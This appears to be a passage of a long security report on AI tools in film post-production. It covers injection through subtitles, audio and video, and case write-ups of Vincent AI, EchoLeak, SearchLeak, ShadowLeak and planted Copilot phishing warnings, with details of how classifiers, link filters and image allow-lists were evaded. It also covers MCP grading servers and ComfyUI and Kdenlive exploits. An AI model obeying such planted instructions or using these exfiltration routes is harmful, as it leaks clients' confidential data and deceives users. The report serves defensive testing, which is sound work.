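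The forum post also treats the answers as evidence about the model's underlying character, because the model answered yes when asked whether it was conscious. Several readers objected that the answers were probably plausible continuations of the text, and some replies did look like unfilled templates. The security finding doesn't depend on this dispute, because the service followed text it should have translated either way. The Decoder adds that another user got instructions for making drugs and malware the same way.

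It is unclear whether Google has fixed the fault. Android Authority reported on 9 February that the company had not commented, and that switching to Classic mode avoided the behaviour. Google does not seem to have announced a fix since, and users could not tell an unannounced fix on its servers from an injection attempt that failed. The person who described the fault on the forum decided not to report it to Google, on the grounds that the company's reward programme for AI bugs excludes prompt injection.

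In all these cases the user typed the instruction, so nobody was deceived. In a production, the same two lines could arrive inside a supplier's file. A company with no Korean reader would naturally check the Korean subtitles by pasting them into a free translator. If the subtitles still contain a planted instruction, the translator will process it too.

### Routes into subtitles and dubs

None of the studies above tested a subtitling product, so what follows applies their results by inference. A subtitle translation tool may read much more than the dialogue list. Bureau Veritas' *Attacking AI Video Processing Tools*, written by a security engineer, distinguishes the streams that a video tool extracts, including the speech transcript, subtitle track, on-screen text and images. It offers software that makes test videos in which these streams disagree, to test whether a tool that screens one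 stream lets something through in another. It reports no measured results.

| Route | How an outsider's words get in |
|---|---|
| Script, sent along for context | Dialogue, stage directions and notes, including the hidden text that courts have found in filings |
| Transcript of the sound | Any audible voice, such as an archive interview, a radio in the background or a bystander |
| Text on screen | Signs, letters, phone displays and captions burned into archive footage |
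| Subtitle file | The supplier's lines, plus comments that some file formats allow and players never show |

Dubbing uses the same routes, but the translated line then goes to an actor or a synthetic voice. Fixing an error found after recording requires a new recording as well as a corrected file.

Speech has received the most study. Many tools turn sound into text first and pass the text to an LLM, so a spoken instruction reaches the model as another line of dialogue. Newer audio-language models take in the sound directly, so an attacker may not need audible words. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, altered 15-second recordings so that the changes resembled the natural echo of a room. They adjusted each recording using 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others. Across 13 models,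 the average success rate was between 79% and 96%, depending on the attack's goal. The goals included making the model refuse the user's request or act as if it could not hear the recording, either of which would leave a gap in a subtitling tool's output.

The attack requires access to the model's internal parameters, which most people who might want to sabotage a television series don't have. However, access to a closely related open version of a commercial model can be enough, and Chen and colleagues also manipulated voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure. They list online videos, recorded conversations and meeting transcription among the realistic settings for the attack, and archive footage would be another.

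Plainly audible instructions are much easier to make. Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, inserted spoken commands into recordings and gave them to five models. Resistance rates differed by more than 90 percentage points between the best and worst models, and no model was best against every kind of attack. Commands were often most effective at the beginning of a recording. Models that scored higher on following instructions tended to resist less, but with only five models, this is weak evidence of a general trend.

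For video, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, built a benchmark in which an instruction appears as black text on a white card for three seconds at the start, middle or end of a clip. A simple classifier could detect from a model's internal activity, almost without error, whether the model was following the user or the card. Shifting that activity towards the user's request could stop the attack, although the simplest version of this method made the model worse at the request itself. Only someone who runs the model can do this, so it doesn't help a production that uses an online AI translation service.

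A video model may also never receive a frame that shows the card. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 16 frames from a two-minute video, about eight seconds apart, so a four-second clip can fall between two of them. If a tool takes a frame every T seconds, a card that appears at a random point for L seconds, with L smaller than T, has an L/T chance of being captured. For a three-second card and an eight-second gap, that is 3/8, or 38%. If a tester plants an instruction on a sign and sees no effect, the tool may simply have skipped that frame, so the tester should first check with a harmless marker that the tool reads signs at all. The tool can also miss a real sign that the plot depends on for the same reason.

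### Faults that a quality score hides

Suppliers often describe translation quality with an automatic score, but a wrong output can score higher than a correct one. BLEU, the most common score, counts the word sequences that an output shares with a human reference translation. Sun and Miceli-Barone give an example in which the reference asks which movies are still banned in Australia for being offensive. A good translation that used "films" and "offensiveness" scored 23. An output that answered the question instead of translating it, saying no movies are banned there, scored 39 because it repeated the last six words of the reference.

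Newer scores come from models trained to predict human ratings, but they also miss some errors. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports that one such score, XCOMET-XL, rose for a small model's Javanese translations while an LLM judge recorded a sharp fall in quality. According to the paper, the model had apparently written Indonesian and the score did not detect it. A production team that can't read Javanese would have taken the higher score to mean the translations had improved.

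Averages also hide errors in single lines. Suppose an episode has 700 subtitles with an average score of 85 out of 100, and an injected note makes the translator drop one of them. Even if the missing line counts as zero, the average falls only to 84.88, though that line might be the one where the clerk confesses. An altered name lowers the score even less, because the rest of the sentence is correct, but the production could face legal trouble if the corrupt official in the Korean version is given the name of a real politician.

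Drama is full of questions, and a model may answer one instead of translating it. If the clerk is asked "Did you take the money?" and the Korean subtitle says "No", the subtitle still has a plausible length and the right timing, and nobody in an English-speaking office would notice the error. The 2024 attacks produced the same fault.

A missing line doesn't prove an attack, because a model may refuse to translate text it classes as offensive. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that refusals by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reached 8% on two collections of online posts when translation guidelines were added to the prompt, probably because the guidelines asked the model to preserve profanity. A crime series could lose lines in the same way, so a tester needs to run the same scene without the planted text before blaming the injection.

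Some checks don't require knowing the language. A program can count lines in and out, compare the question marks, and look for each character's name in the spelling the company approved. Sun and Miceli-Barone warn that a failed translation may still end in a question mark, so a pass proves little, but a mismatch is easy to find and worth checking. A threat softened into a request would pass all of these checks, and the company would have to pay someone who reads Korean to find it.

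## Client and research assistants whose answers load links or run code

Unlike a wrong subtitle, an answer in a chat window can do harm before anyone reads it. The window is usually a web page, so the browser loads any pictures and runs any scripts in the answer. Since 2025, security researchers have shown how an outsider could use this to steal passwords from users of a legal research tool and private email from Microsoft's office assistant.

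### How an answer turns into an action

Most chat tools let the model format its answers in Markdown or HTML. Markdown is a shorthand that uses a few punctuation marks to indicate bold type, links or pictures, and HTML is the language of web pages. The chat program converts Markdown into HTML and passes the result to the browser, which cannot distinguish HTML written by the company's programmers from HTML that came from the model.

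Pictures are the least obvious danger. To show one, the browser sends a request to the server named in the picture's address, and the rest of that address can hold almost any text. Suppose the law firm's assistant has looked up the lead actor's fee for *The Ferry Office*, and a planted instruction makes it end its answer with a picture whose address contains the fee. When the browser requests the picture, the attacker's server logs the full address, including the fee. The picture doesn't need to exist, and the lawyer sees at most a broken-image symbol.

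A link can leak data the same way, but only if the reader clicks it. A script can do more because it runs in the reader's browser while the reader is logged in. In each case, an outsider's text enters the model's context, the model writes markup, a browser or mail program acts on it, and data leaks. Blocking any of these steps prevents the leak.

### Vincent AI

In December 2025, PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* described how one document uploaded to Vincent AI, vLex's tool for legal research and case analysis, could put a false log-in page on a lawyer's screen. vLex listed eight of the top ten global law firms among its customers, and Clio, which sells software for running law practices, had just bought it for $1 billion.

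The security company's testers prepared an independent study of case law, the kind of document a lawyer might find online. At the bottom, in white text, they added an invented witness quotation that contained HTML. A user then selected the document and asked Vincent to list its direct quotations, one per line. Vincent listed them all, including the hidden one with its HTML. The browser treated the HTML as part of Vincent's own page and covered the screen with a page from the testers' server that imitated the vLex log-in. The server logged whatever the user typed there.

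Vincent did roughly what the user had asked. The request for quotations already required the model to copy anything that looked like one, so the hidden text didn't need to override the system prompt or change the task. Training a model to resist planted instructions might therefore not have helped much. A lawyer who asked for a summary might have been safe, but PromptArmor reported no comparison between requests and no success rate.

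The testers also got scripts to run in the user's browser. One displayed the user's session cookies, which are strings that a website stores in the browser to keep the user logged in. Anyone who copies such a cookie can often act as that user. PromptArmor inferred from this test that an attacker could have stolen the cookies and reached client data. Because Vincent saved its chats, a script in an answer would run again each time the user opened the chat. Deleting the original document would presumably not have removed the script.

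PromptArmor said it had not found a way to run code on vLex's servers or to take data from other customers. It reported the faults privately, and vLex changed the product in line with PromptArmor's recommendations before the article appeared.

PromptArmor advised firms to ban uploads from unverified internet sources and to keep doubtful documents in labelled collections that only authorised people can open, so that the tool is less likely to use them when answering a colleague's question. A litigator can apply the ban to a case-law study found online, but not to the other side's evidence, which is unverified by nature. Analysing that evidence is much of the tool's purpose.

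*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), defines this kind of fault as a failure to check and clean a model's output sufficiently before passing it to another component. Anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence what it writes, so unchecked output gives them indirect use of whatever receives it, which in Vincent's case was the browser. OWASP's other examples include a database that runs queries written by a model, and a command line that runs its commands, which is a concern for tools that control programs on a workstation.

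OWASP separates this fault from overreliance, in which people trust a model's answers too much. The false log-in page could appear even if a lawyer read every answer sceptically. Scepticism would help only when the page asked for a password.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, answers questions using an employee's email, files and chat history. Outsiders can't use it, but in January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, found that a stranger could get data out of it by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account of the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

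The email had no effect until Copilot read it. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches for related passages and adds them to the context. Microsoft has not published how the search works, but systems like this commonly turn each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and compare it with the question's vector. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector c, (q · c) / (|q| |c|), which is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing.

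An email about one subject would match few questions, so the team wrote a long one with many sections. Each section had a different staff topic as its heading, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions. Copilot then retrieved the email in response to questions on various subjects.

Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the email got past all of them:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
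|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for prompt injections in incoming text | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removes outside links and pictures from answers | It missed a less common Markdown form, which gives the address separately |
| A list of servers from which the browser may load pictures for Copilot's page | Microsoft Teams was on the list, and one of its services would fetch any address passed to it |
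| References that show which documents an answer used | The email asked its reader never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

The instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive information available in the address of a picture. Copilot included the picture in its answer, the browser requested it from Teams, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's server. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

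Ravia argues that the central fault was that text in an email from outside the company could direct the model to data from inside it, which he calls an LLM scope violation. A safeguard should therefore check where an instruction comes from and what data it would access, as well as whether it sounds like an attack. This seems right for EchoLeak, where each sentence could have passed as an ordinary request to an employee. It is harder to apply to a contract-review tool, because legitimate contracts constantly refer to other documents.

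The finders called the attack "zero-click", which is accurate in the sense that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but the victim did have to use Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume an employee who at least occasionally asks Copilot to summarise email or find information. They also note that Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attacker needed the picture to get the data out.

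Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public on 11 June, and said that no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from a production system. This is a slight overstatement, since the only known theft was the researchers' demonstration, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), a comment on Ravia's article, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia claims only that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or restricted what an attacker could take.

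### SearchLeak

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another way to get data out of Copilot, through its company-wide search page. The page accepted a search query as part of its web address, so a link could open it with the search already filled in. Copilot treated that text as instructions and carried them out as soon as the page opened. Varonis' researchers wrote a link that made Copilot find an email and put the email's title in the address of a picture.

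Microsoft had a safeguard against pictures in answers. Once an answer was complete, the software wrapped it in a marker that made the browser show any HTML as plain text. But Copilot displays its answers while it is still writing them, so the browser requested the picture, and sent the email title with that request, before it received the marker.

The browser would still load pictures only from approved servers, including those of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can look up a picture from its address, so its servers requested the picture from the attacker's address, and that request contained the title. The list of approved servers that Ravia had printed in 2025 already had Bing on it. An approved list therefore offers little protection if one of its servers will fetch any address a stranger supplies.

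The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so it was hard for staff or link filters to recognise as dangerous. Varonis's worked example takes only an email title, though that can be enough to cause harm if it contains a security code. Varonis warns that the attack could also have reached calendars, meeting notes and company files, which is plausible assuming Copilot had the same access as the employee.

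Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis' account, says that Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw and knew of no exploitation. It labels the flaw critical but gives it 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, which is a medium score. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), EchoLeak received 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

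CVSS calculates a score from fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether a user has to do anything. Changing only the answer to the user question in SearchLeak's entry, from yes to no, raises its score from 6.5 to 7.5, the same as the database's score for EchoLeak. A full point is a large reduction for requiring one click on a link to Microsoft's own site.

In August, OWASP (2026) moved improper output handling from fifth place to tenth in its list of the ten main risks for LLM applications. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry now explicitly covers programs that automatically load outside resources, the behaviour that both Copilot attacks exploited. Three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote among practitioners and a quarter from a collection of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners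 voted prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten based on the incidents alone.

Invicti, which sells security testing, repeats OWASP's explanation that the count of prompt injections is low because companies put effort into preventing them. How incidents are classified may matter as much. Microsoft's advisory classifies SearchLeak as command injection, a category older than language models, and *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, does the same for EchoLeak. A count of incidents by cause could therefore miss some of the best-known prompt injections. Tenth place doesn't justify a law firm skipping the test, because one attack can involve several of the listed risks at once.

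### The three conditions and the law firm's mailbox

Willison names three conditions that together make a leak possible: the system has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker can write, and it can send data out. Companies usually add each capability for a good reason, and often at different times, so nobody may notice when a tool meets the third condition.

A fourth case, ShadowLeak, most closely resembles an assistant that works from a mailbox. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the target was ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a Gmail account. An email with hidden instructions made the agent look for sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated controlled tests. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's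 browser and the security software on their computer might not have recorded anything.

| Case | Text from outside | Private data | Way out | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent AI | False quotation in an uploaded document | The user's password | The attacker's page, shown inside the answer | Asked for quotations, then typed the password |
| EchoLeak | A stranger's email | Email, files and chats in Copilot's context | A picture, by way of Teams | Asked Copilot a question |
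| SearchLeak | Instructions inside a link | Email and other company data | A picture, by way of Bing | Clicked the link |
| ShadowLeak | Hidden text in an email | The Gmail inbox | A web visit from the provider's servers | Used the agent with Gmail connected |

Vincent AI fits the conditions only loosely, because the model never had the password. The attack used the model to show a convincing page to someone who had it. A research tool with no access to client files could still have this fault.

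The law firm's client-communication assistant meets all three conditions as soon as the firm switches it on. The rest of this paragraph is inferred from these cases, none of which involved a product made for answering a production's clients. A message from someone claiming to be a stunt coordinator and asking about shooting dates on *The Ferry Office* enters the same context as the actors' agreements, and the assistant's reply can carry confidential details out. EchoLeak had to use an image and a route through Teams because Copilot could not send email, but this assistant sends email as part of its normal work.

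Having a lawyer approve each reply can catch a fee quoted in plain sight, if the lawyer is paying attention, but it may not stop data leaking through pictures. If the approval window displays formatted drafts and loads pictures from outside servers, the data leaves when the draft appears on the screen, before the lawyer can delete it. SearchLeak's timing makes the problem worse, because a window that shows the draft while the model is writing it may load the picture before a filter has checked the finished text.

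An attack on the assistant can also harm the firm's clients. OWASP's examples include email templates filled with unchecked model output, which can lead to phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other information. If a reply from the firm contained a planted link, the production company would receive it from an address it trusts, in answer to its own question.

Limiting the assistant to the sender's own matter would reduce what an outsider could obtain without making it useless. The program would have to enforce the limit when it loads the context, instead of leaving it to the system prompt. Some risk would remain, because senders can forge addresses, clients forward other people's messages, and a matter's file usually contains notes that the firm would not want its own client to read. The file on the lead actor's contract, for example, might show how much more the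 producers were willing to pay.

### Planted warnings in summaries

An answer can also do harm without any code. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes emails with instructions that made Copilot add a false security warning to the end of an otherwise accurate summary. The recipient saw a notice about a sign-in from an unknown device and a link for securing the account. The attacker could make the instructions hard to see in the email, as with the hidden text in court filings, while Copilot still read them.

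Permiso, a security company, tried three ways of summarising an email with Copilot, and the results differed:

| Where the user asked for the summary | What Permiso saw |
|---|---|
| "Summarize" button in Outlook, Microsoft's mail program | Refused a crude attempt; less predictable with longer, more natural emails |
| Copilot's chat pane in Outlook | Usually ignored or refused the instructions, but followed them in some mail programs |
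| Copilot in Teams | Most likely to add the attacker's text to a normal summary |

Permiso gives no counts, so the order is a rough impression. It still matters for testing, because staff treat all three as one product. A firm that tested only the chat pane could conclude that its mail summaries were safe, while its lawyers read the same emails through Teams.

The testers also found that Copilot could look up recent Teams messages and put them into the planted link. Clicking the link would have sent those messages to the attacker. The click was the only step the attack could not automate, and the false warning gave users a reason to make it. Permiso says theft was not guaranteed, because it depended on the user's permissions and the company's other controls.

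Permiso reported the fault in January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within a week and finished repairing it on 11 March. Hidden instructions had earlier produced similar warnings in Google's Gemini for Workspace. By July, Microsoft (2026) was introducing a filter that quarantines emails with instructions aimed at AI assistants. It should stop crude attempts, but the EchoLeak email got past an earlier filter because it was written like a note to staff.

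Andi Ahmeti, who found the fault for Permiso, said in eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* that the most interesting result was how much more convincing the text became inside the assistant's window. He argued that people have learned to distrust strange emails but not summaries. This is plausible and explains why an attacker would use the method, but neither account reports an experiment with users. People who have seen Copilot make mistakes may be more suspicious than he expects.

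The most profitable false statement in a production would probably concern money. Someone posing as a location owner could email the law firm, and an instruction planted in the email could make the assistant end its summary with a note that the owner's bank details have changed. The lawyer might then pass the new details to the production accountant, who would pay the wrong account. The summary contains no link, picture or script, so a check for improper output handling would find nothing wrong with it. The lawyer could catch the fraud by opening the original email, or the accountant by phoning the owner on a number already in the file.

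## Colour-grading and image tools that run outside code

A false note about a location owner's bank details does harm only if the lawyer passes it on. A colour-grading assistant's answer often takes effect without anyone reviewing it, because the grading program can carry it out as soon as it arrives. The colourist's computer may also load extensions, models and project files from strangers, some of which contain executable code.

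### From a request to a picture

The colourist on *The Ferry Office* might ask the assistant to match the harbour scenes in episode four to a still from episode one. The assistant sends the model the request, some information about the project and a list of the tools it can call. The model may return settings, a colour table or commands.

The simplest settings follow the colour decision list (CDL) standard, which gives red, green and blue each a slope, an offset and a power. If x is a pixel's brightness in one colour, from 0 for black to 1 for full strength, the new value is (slope · x + offset)^power. A look-up table (LUT) can describe more complicated changes. It stores an output colour for each point on a grid of input colours, and the program estimates the colours in between. With the common size of 33 points per channel, a LUT holds 33³ = 35,937 colours. CDLs and LUTs contain only numbers,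 so a program that reads them properly does not run any code from them.

Some tools match a reference still without a language model. They can adjust each colour channel until its average and spread equal those of the still, using y = (x − μₛ) · σᵣ/σₛ + μᵣ, where μ is the average, σ the standard deviation, s the shot and r the reference. These tools don't interpret text, so a sentence written across the still has no effect as an instruction, though someone could manipulate the grade by altering the still. A model that takes images as input may also interpret the sentence.

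DaVinci Resolve, Blackmagic Design's editing and grading program, gained an MCP server in September 2026 (Beier, 2026, *Resolve 21.1 Adds MCP and Presets for Automation*). According to ilSoftware.it's *DaVinci Resolve 21.1 arriva con nuove funzioni per montaggio e produzione*, assistants such as Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex can use only the functions that the server and Resolve's scripting interface offer, and don't imitate a user's clicks.

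The server comes only with the paid Studio edition. Blackmagic also moved Python scripting there because people had been using scripts to unlock paid features in the free edition, according to the release notes in No Film School's *DaVinci Resolve Gets AI Assistant Integration and Other New Features*. The change probably also leaves fewer computers on which an outside script can control Resolve.

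Creative Bloq's *Adobe wants an AI agent to do your Premiere Pro editing* describes a demonstration in which Adobe's agent adjusted colour and exposure across a whole sequence at once. This saves hours of repetitive work, but one bad instruction could change every shot.

### Fixed tools and free code

The input that the MCP server accepts mostly determines what an injected instruction can do on the workstation. Some servers offer a fixed set of operations, and others run whatever code the model writes.

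Glama's *Codex DaVinci Resolve MCP* documents an independent server of the first type. The server has 27 tools, each with set inputs, such as the clips to change and the LUT file to apply. The model can't send it Python or operating-system commands, and it reads and writes only in folders that the user has approved. Deleting anything takes two calls. The first shows what would be deleted and returns a single-use code that expires after five minutes, and the second must include that code.

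The two calls protect against accidents better than against an attacker, because the server gives the code to the model, and a model following an injected instruction could make both calls itself. A person can intervene only because the recommended settings make Codex ask the colourist before the second call. Applying a LUT needs no code, since the server classes it as non-destructive. That is reasonable because the colourist can undo it, but someone trying to spoil the picture would want to use the same command.

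Gursky's *DaVinci Resolve MCP*, an open-source server, comes closer to an automatic grader. It can save a snapshot of a clip's grade, check a CDL before applying it, copy grades between clips and export LUTs. It covers all 336 methods in Resolve's scripting interface and treats camera originals as read-only. But it can also install Lua and Python scripts, as well as DCTLs, which are small programs that calculate colour on the graphics card. The server marks what it installs so that it can remove it later, but it doesn't restrict what a script does while it runs.

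Gursky's server also poses a confidentiality risk even without an attacker. When it analyses footage, it sends images to the assistant by default if the assistant can accept them. If the model runs online, unreleased frames are sent over the internet unless the user turns this off.

Blender, a free program for 3D modelling and visual effects, goes furthest, with an MCP server that runs Python code written by a model. Blender warns that the server does this "without any guards in place to protect your data". The warning covers deleting data and sending it elsewhere. Blender recommends using a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the real one, or a system without sensitive information. An effects artist would struggle to follow the second suggestion, because the unreleased film is itself sensitive. A virtual machine with only one scene and no network connection would be more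 practical, if the model can run inside it.

| Server | What the model can send | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Resolve server with fixed tools | Calls to 27 operations | Approved folders, two-step deletion, a log of every call |
| Gursky's Resolve server | Calls to the whole scripting interface, and scripts to install | Grade snapshots, checks on settings, protected camera originals |
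| Blender's server | Any Python code | Nothing in the server itself |

Free-form code does have the advantage of handling requests that the designer of a fixed menu didn't foresee. In Blender's own example, the model has to find objects with a lot of detail that take up little of the final picture, a task that needed no special tool. It identified a coat and an object resembling an alphabet poster as worth simplifying, but missed a setting that doubled the coat's detail in the final render.

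A fixed menu also restricts only the server it belongs to. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on the computer directly if their settings allow it. If the Resolve server rejects Python, a tester should therefore check whether the same injected instruction can make the agent write and run a script without the server.

### The Disney theft

Attackers have got code onto artists' computers without going through a grading assistant. Many artists generate images with ComfyUI, an open-source program in which users connect boxes, called nodes, into a workflow. Anyone can write extensions that add new nodes. Onitza-Klugman, McNamara and Ward (2024), in *Don't Get Too Comfortable*, counted more than 1,300 extensions and showed that ComfyUI runs every Python file in its extensions folder when it starts. An extension written by a stranger therefore runs with the same permissions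 as the artist.

In early 2024 Ryan Mitchell Kramer posted a program on GitHub and elsewhere, presenting it as a tool for making AI art. It contained a malicious file that gave him access to users' computers. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*, which summarises his plea agreement, doesn't name the program, but 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* identifies it as a ComfyUI extension.

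In April or May 2024 an employee of the Walt Disney Company downloaded it onto a personal computer. Kramer got into an online account where the employee stored personal and work passwords, and used it to get into the employee's account on Slack, the messaging system Disney used. In May he downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of confidential data from thousands of Slack channels.

In July Kramer contacted the employee by email and on Discord, a chat service, posing as a member of a Russian hacktivist group called NullBulge, and threatened to publish what he had. The employee didn't reply. On 12 July Kramer released the Slack files, together with the employee's bank, medical and personal information.

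TechRadar's *Hacker pleads guilty to illegally accessing Disney Slack channels* reports that the breach involved more than 10,000 channels and exposed images, source code and credentials. Disney later replaced Slack with Microsoft Teams. The hacker, Kramer, pleaded guilty to two felonies, accessing a computer to obtain information and threatening to damage a protected computer. He also admitted getting into the computers and accounts of at least two other people who had downloaded the file. In May 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison, MyNewsLA reported.

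The theft involved no prompt injection or model failure. A security test of Disney's approved AI tools would have missed it, because the employee ran the program at home. Moving to Teams doesn't address the cause either, since a thief can use a stolen password to log in to Teams too. Kramer would have gained far less from a computer that held no passwords or logged-in accounts, which is the best reason to try unfamiliar image tools on a separate machine.

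### ComfyUI servers open to the internet

Kramer had to persuade people to install something, but an attacker can skip that step when ComfyUI runs on a server open to the internet, because ComfyUI has no built-in login. Onitza-Klugman and colleagues found that users instead relied on advice to put a separate password-checking program in front of it.

Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes a campaign that the company, which maps computers on the internet, discovered in March 2026. Censys found more than 1,000 ComfyUI servers that an attacker could reach, but the number of victims was smaller. The attackers' log from one scan of about 6,400 addresses lists 624 running ComfyUI, 214 vulnerable and 97 successfully attacked, or about 16% of the ComfyUI servers. The true success rate may be lower because the attackers' logs include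 many decoy servers that researchers set up, which Censys excluded from its own count.

The attackers' software looked for installed nodes designed to run Python code. If it found none, it tried to install one through ComfyUI-Manager, an add-on for installing extensions. It made the attacking workflow finish normally, so that no error appeared, and then erased the server's job history. The infected servers mined cryptocurrency and relayed other people's internet traffic. An artist might have noticed only that images took longer to generate.

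Deleting the mining program didn't end the infection. Later versions altered the workflow that opens at start-up and left behind a node disguised as a performance monitor, which downloaded the malware again every six hours. A company that finds such an infection would do better to rebuild the server than to clean it.

Censys reports no stolen pictures, and this attacker seems to have wanted the graphics cards. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *ComfyUI stored XSS and path traversal vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers four flaws that ComfyUI had fixed in version 0.28.0. Two of them are more directly useful to someone who wants an unreleased film, because they let an outsider read image files from the server without logging in. According to the advisory, they expose only files that the server can open as images, but on a film production's server those would include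 the unreleased stills.

CVE-2026-68771, published in July, is worse because it lets an outsider run code. Python programs often save data in a format called pickle, and a malicious pickle file can run commands as soon as a program loads it. NVD's *CVE-2026-68771 Detail* (2026) explains that in ComfyUI 0.23.0 an outsider could, without logging in, upload such a file through the image-upload function and then submit a workflow that loaded it as training data. The security company VulnCheck scored the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

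A score like that applies if the attacker can reach the server. The danger is much smaller if ComfyUI accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. On an effects company's internal network, the danger is somewhere in between, because every freelancer's laptop on the network, and any malware on those laptops, can reach a shared ComfyUI server.

Updating ComfyUI itself doesn't fix flaws in its extensions. In November 2026 the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *画像生成AI「ComfyUI」の拡張機能に欠陥 認証なしで任意のコード実行のおそれ* that versions up to 1.4.1 of the ComfyUI-Easy-Use extension could let outsiders run programs without logging in. ComfyUI-Manager had a similar flaw until version 3.38, according to Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Arbitrary File Upload Leading to RCE in ComfyUI-Manager*. A production therefore needs a list of its extensions and their versions, as well as the version of ComfyUI it runs.

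### Files that act when opened

Project files travel between companies throughout post-production. People generally treat them as documents, although some can make a program run commands.

A flaw in Kdenlive, a free video editor, meant that a malicious project file could take over the computer of anyone who opened it. Kdenlive can make proxies, which are small copies of large video files that are easier to edit. A project file stores the settings for making proxies and can make the editor recreate them whenever someone opens the project. Codean Labs' *CVE-2026-45184* explains that Kdenlive passed those settings without proper checks to FFmpeg, a widely used video converter with some options that can write files or load outside code.

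Codean Labs reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Kdenlive released a fix ten days later. Mardelle (2026), in *Kdenlive 26.04.1 released*, wrote that a grant-funded security audit had found the flaw and that the developers knew of no attacks. He told users who couldn't update to avoid project files they hadn't created, but said that files shared between fully trusted partners posed no risk.

That advice suits hobbyists better than a production, where opening other people's projects is part of the work. Trusting the sender is also not enough, because the effects company on *The Ferry Office* may be honest and still send a project that malware on its computers has infected. If the colourist needs only the order and length of the shots, the editor can send an edit decision list, a plain list of cuts and times, instead of the full project.

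An agent would make this kind of flaw easier to exploit. An assistant told to "load whatever the effects company delivered today" would open a project from an odd address, where a colourist might notice the address and decide not to. Neither Codean Labs nor Mardelle tested Kdenlive with an assistant, so this is an inference from how agents use files.

ComfyUI workflows carry a similar risk, because artists share them on public sites. Onitza-Klugman and colleagues found an extension whose node for selecting a range of colours evaluated the text in its hue box as Python code. The node first removed some dangerous words, but the researchers easily got around this filter. An attacker could hide code in the hue box of a shared workflow, though it would run only if the recipient had the extension installed and started the workflow. The extension's makers didn't respond, so the ComfyUI-Manager team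 marked the extension as unsafe.

Attacking Flowise, an open-source program for building AI agents, required even less from the victim. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Flowise Flaw Gives Attackers Full Server Control*, importing a shared workflow was enough to run a command hidden in its MCP settings, before the user saved or approved anything. Flowise added checks on which commands it would accept, but the researchers who found the flaw said attackers could get around them because the feature exists to run commands. Kdenlive's first fix, which blocks dangerous FFmpeg options, has the same weakness in principle. Its developers planned to add a warning about other unexpected settings in version 26.08.

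Downloaded models can carry code too. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in diffusers, a popular code library for running image generators. The flaws let a malicious model run code on any machine that loaded it, despite a safeguard meant to block custom code.

CERT Polska (2025) found that Mac versions of Resolve before 19.1.3 installed with permissions that let any user, even a guest, alter the program's files. Someone already on the computer with a limited account could use this to gain wider rights. Gursky's server supports Resolve from version 18.5, so a colourist could add an AI assistant to a copy that still has this flaw.

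### A wrong grade that looks intended

An attacker who can't run code may still be able to change the image. Nobody appears to have published a prompt-injection test of a grading product, so the risk of manipulated grades is inferred from how the servers work.

The assistant can read text written by outsiders in clip names, notes, markers and file properties. Gursky's server can read review markers and, with the user's confirmation, write summaries, keywords and clapperboard details into a clip's description. An instruction on a sign in the background of a shot might therefore be saved in the project as ordinary text, where the model could read it again during a later request.

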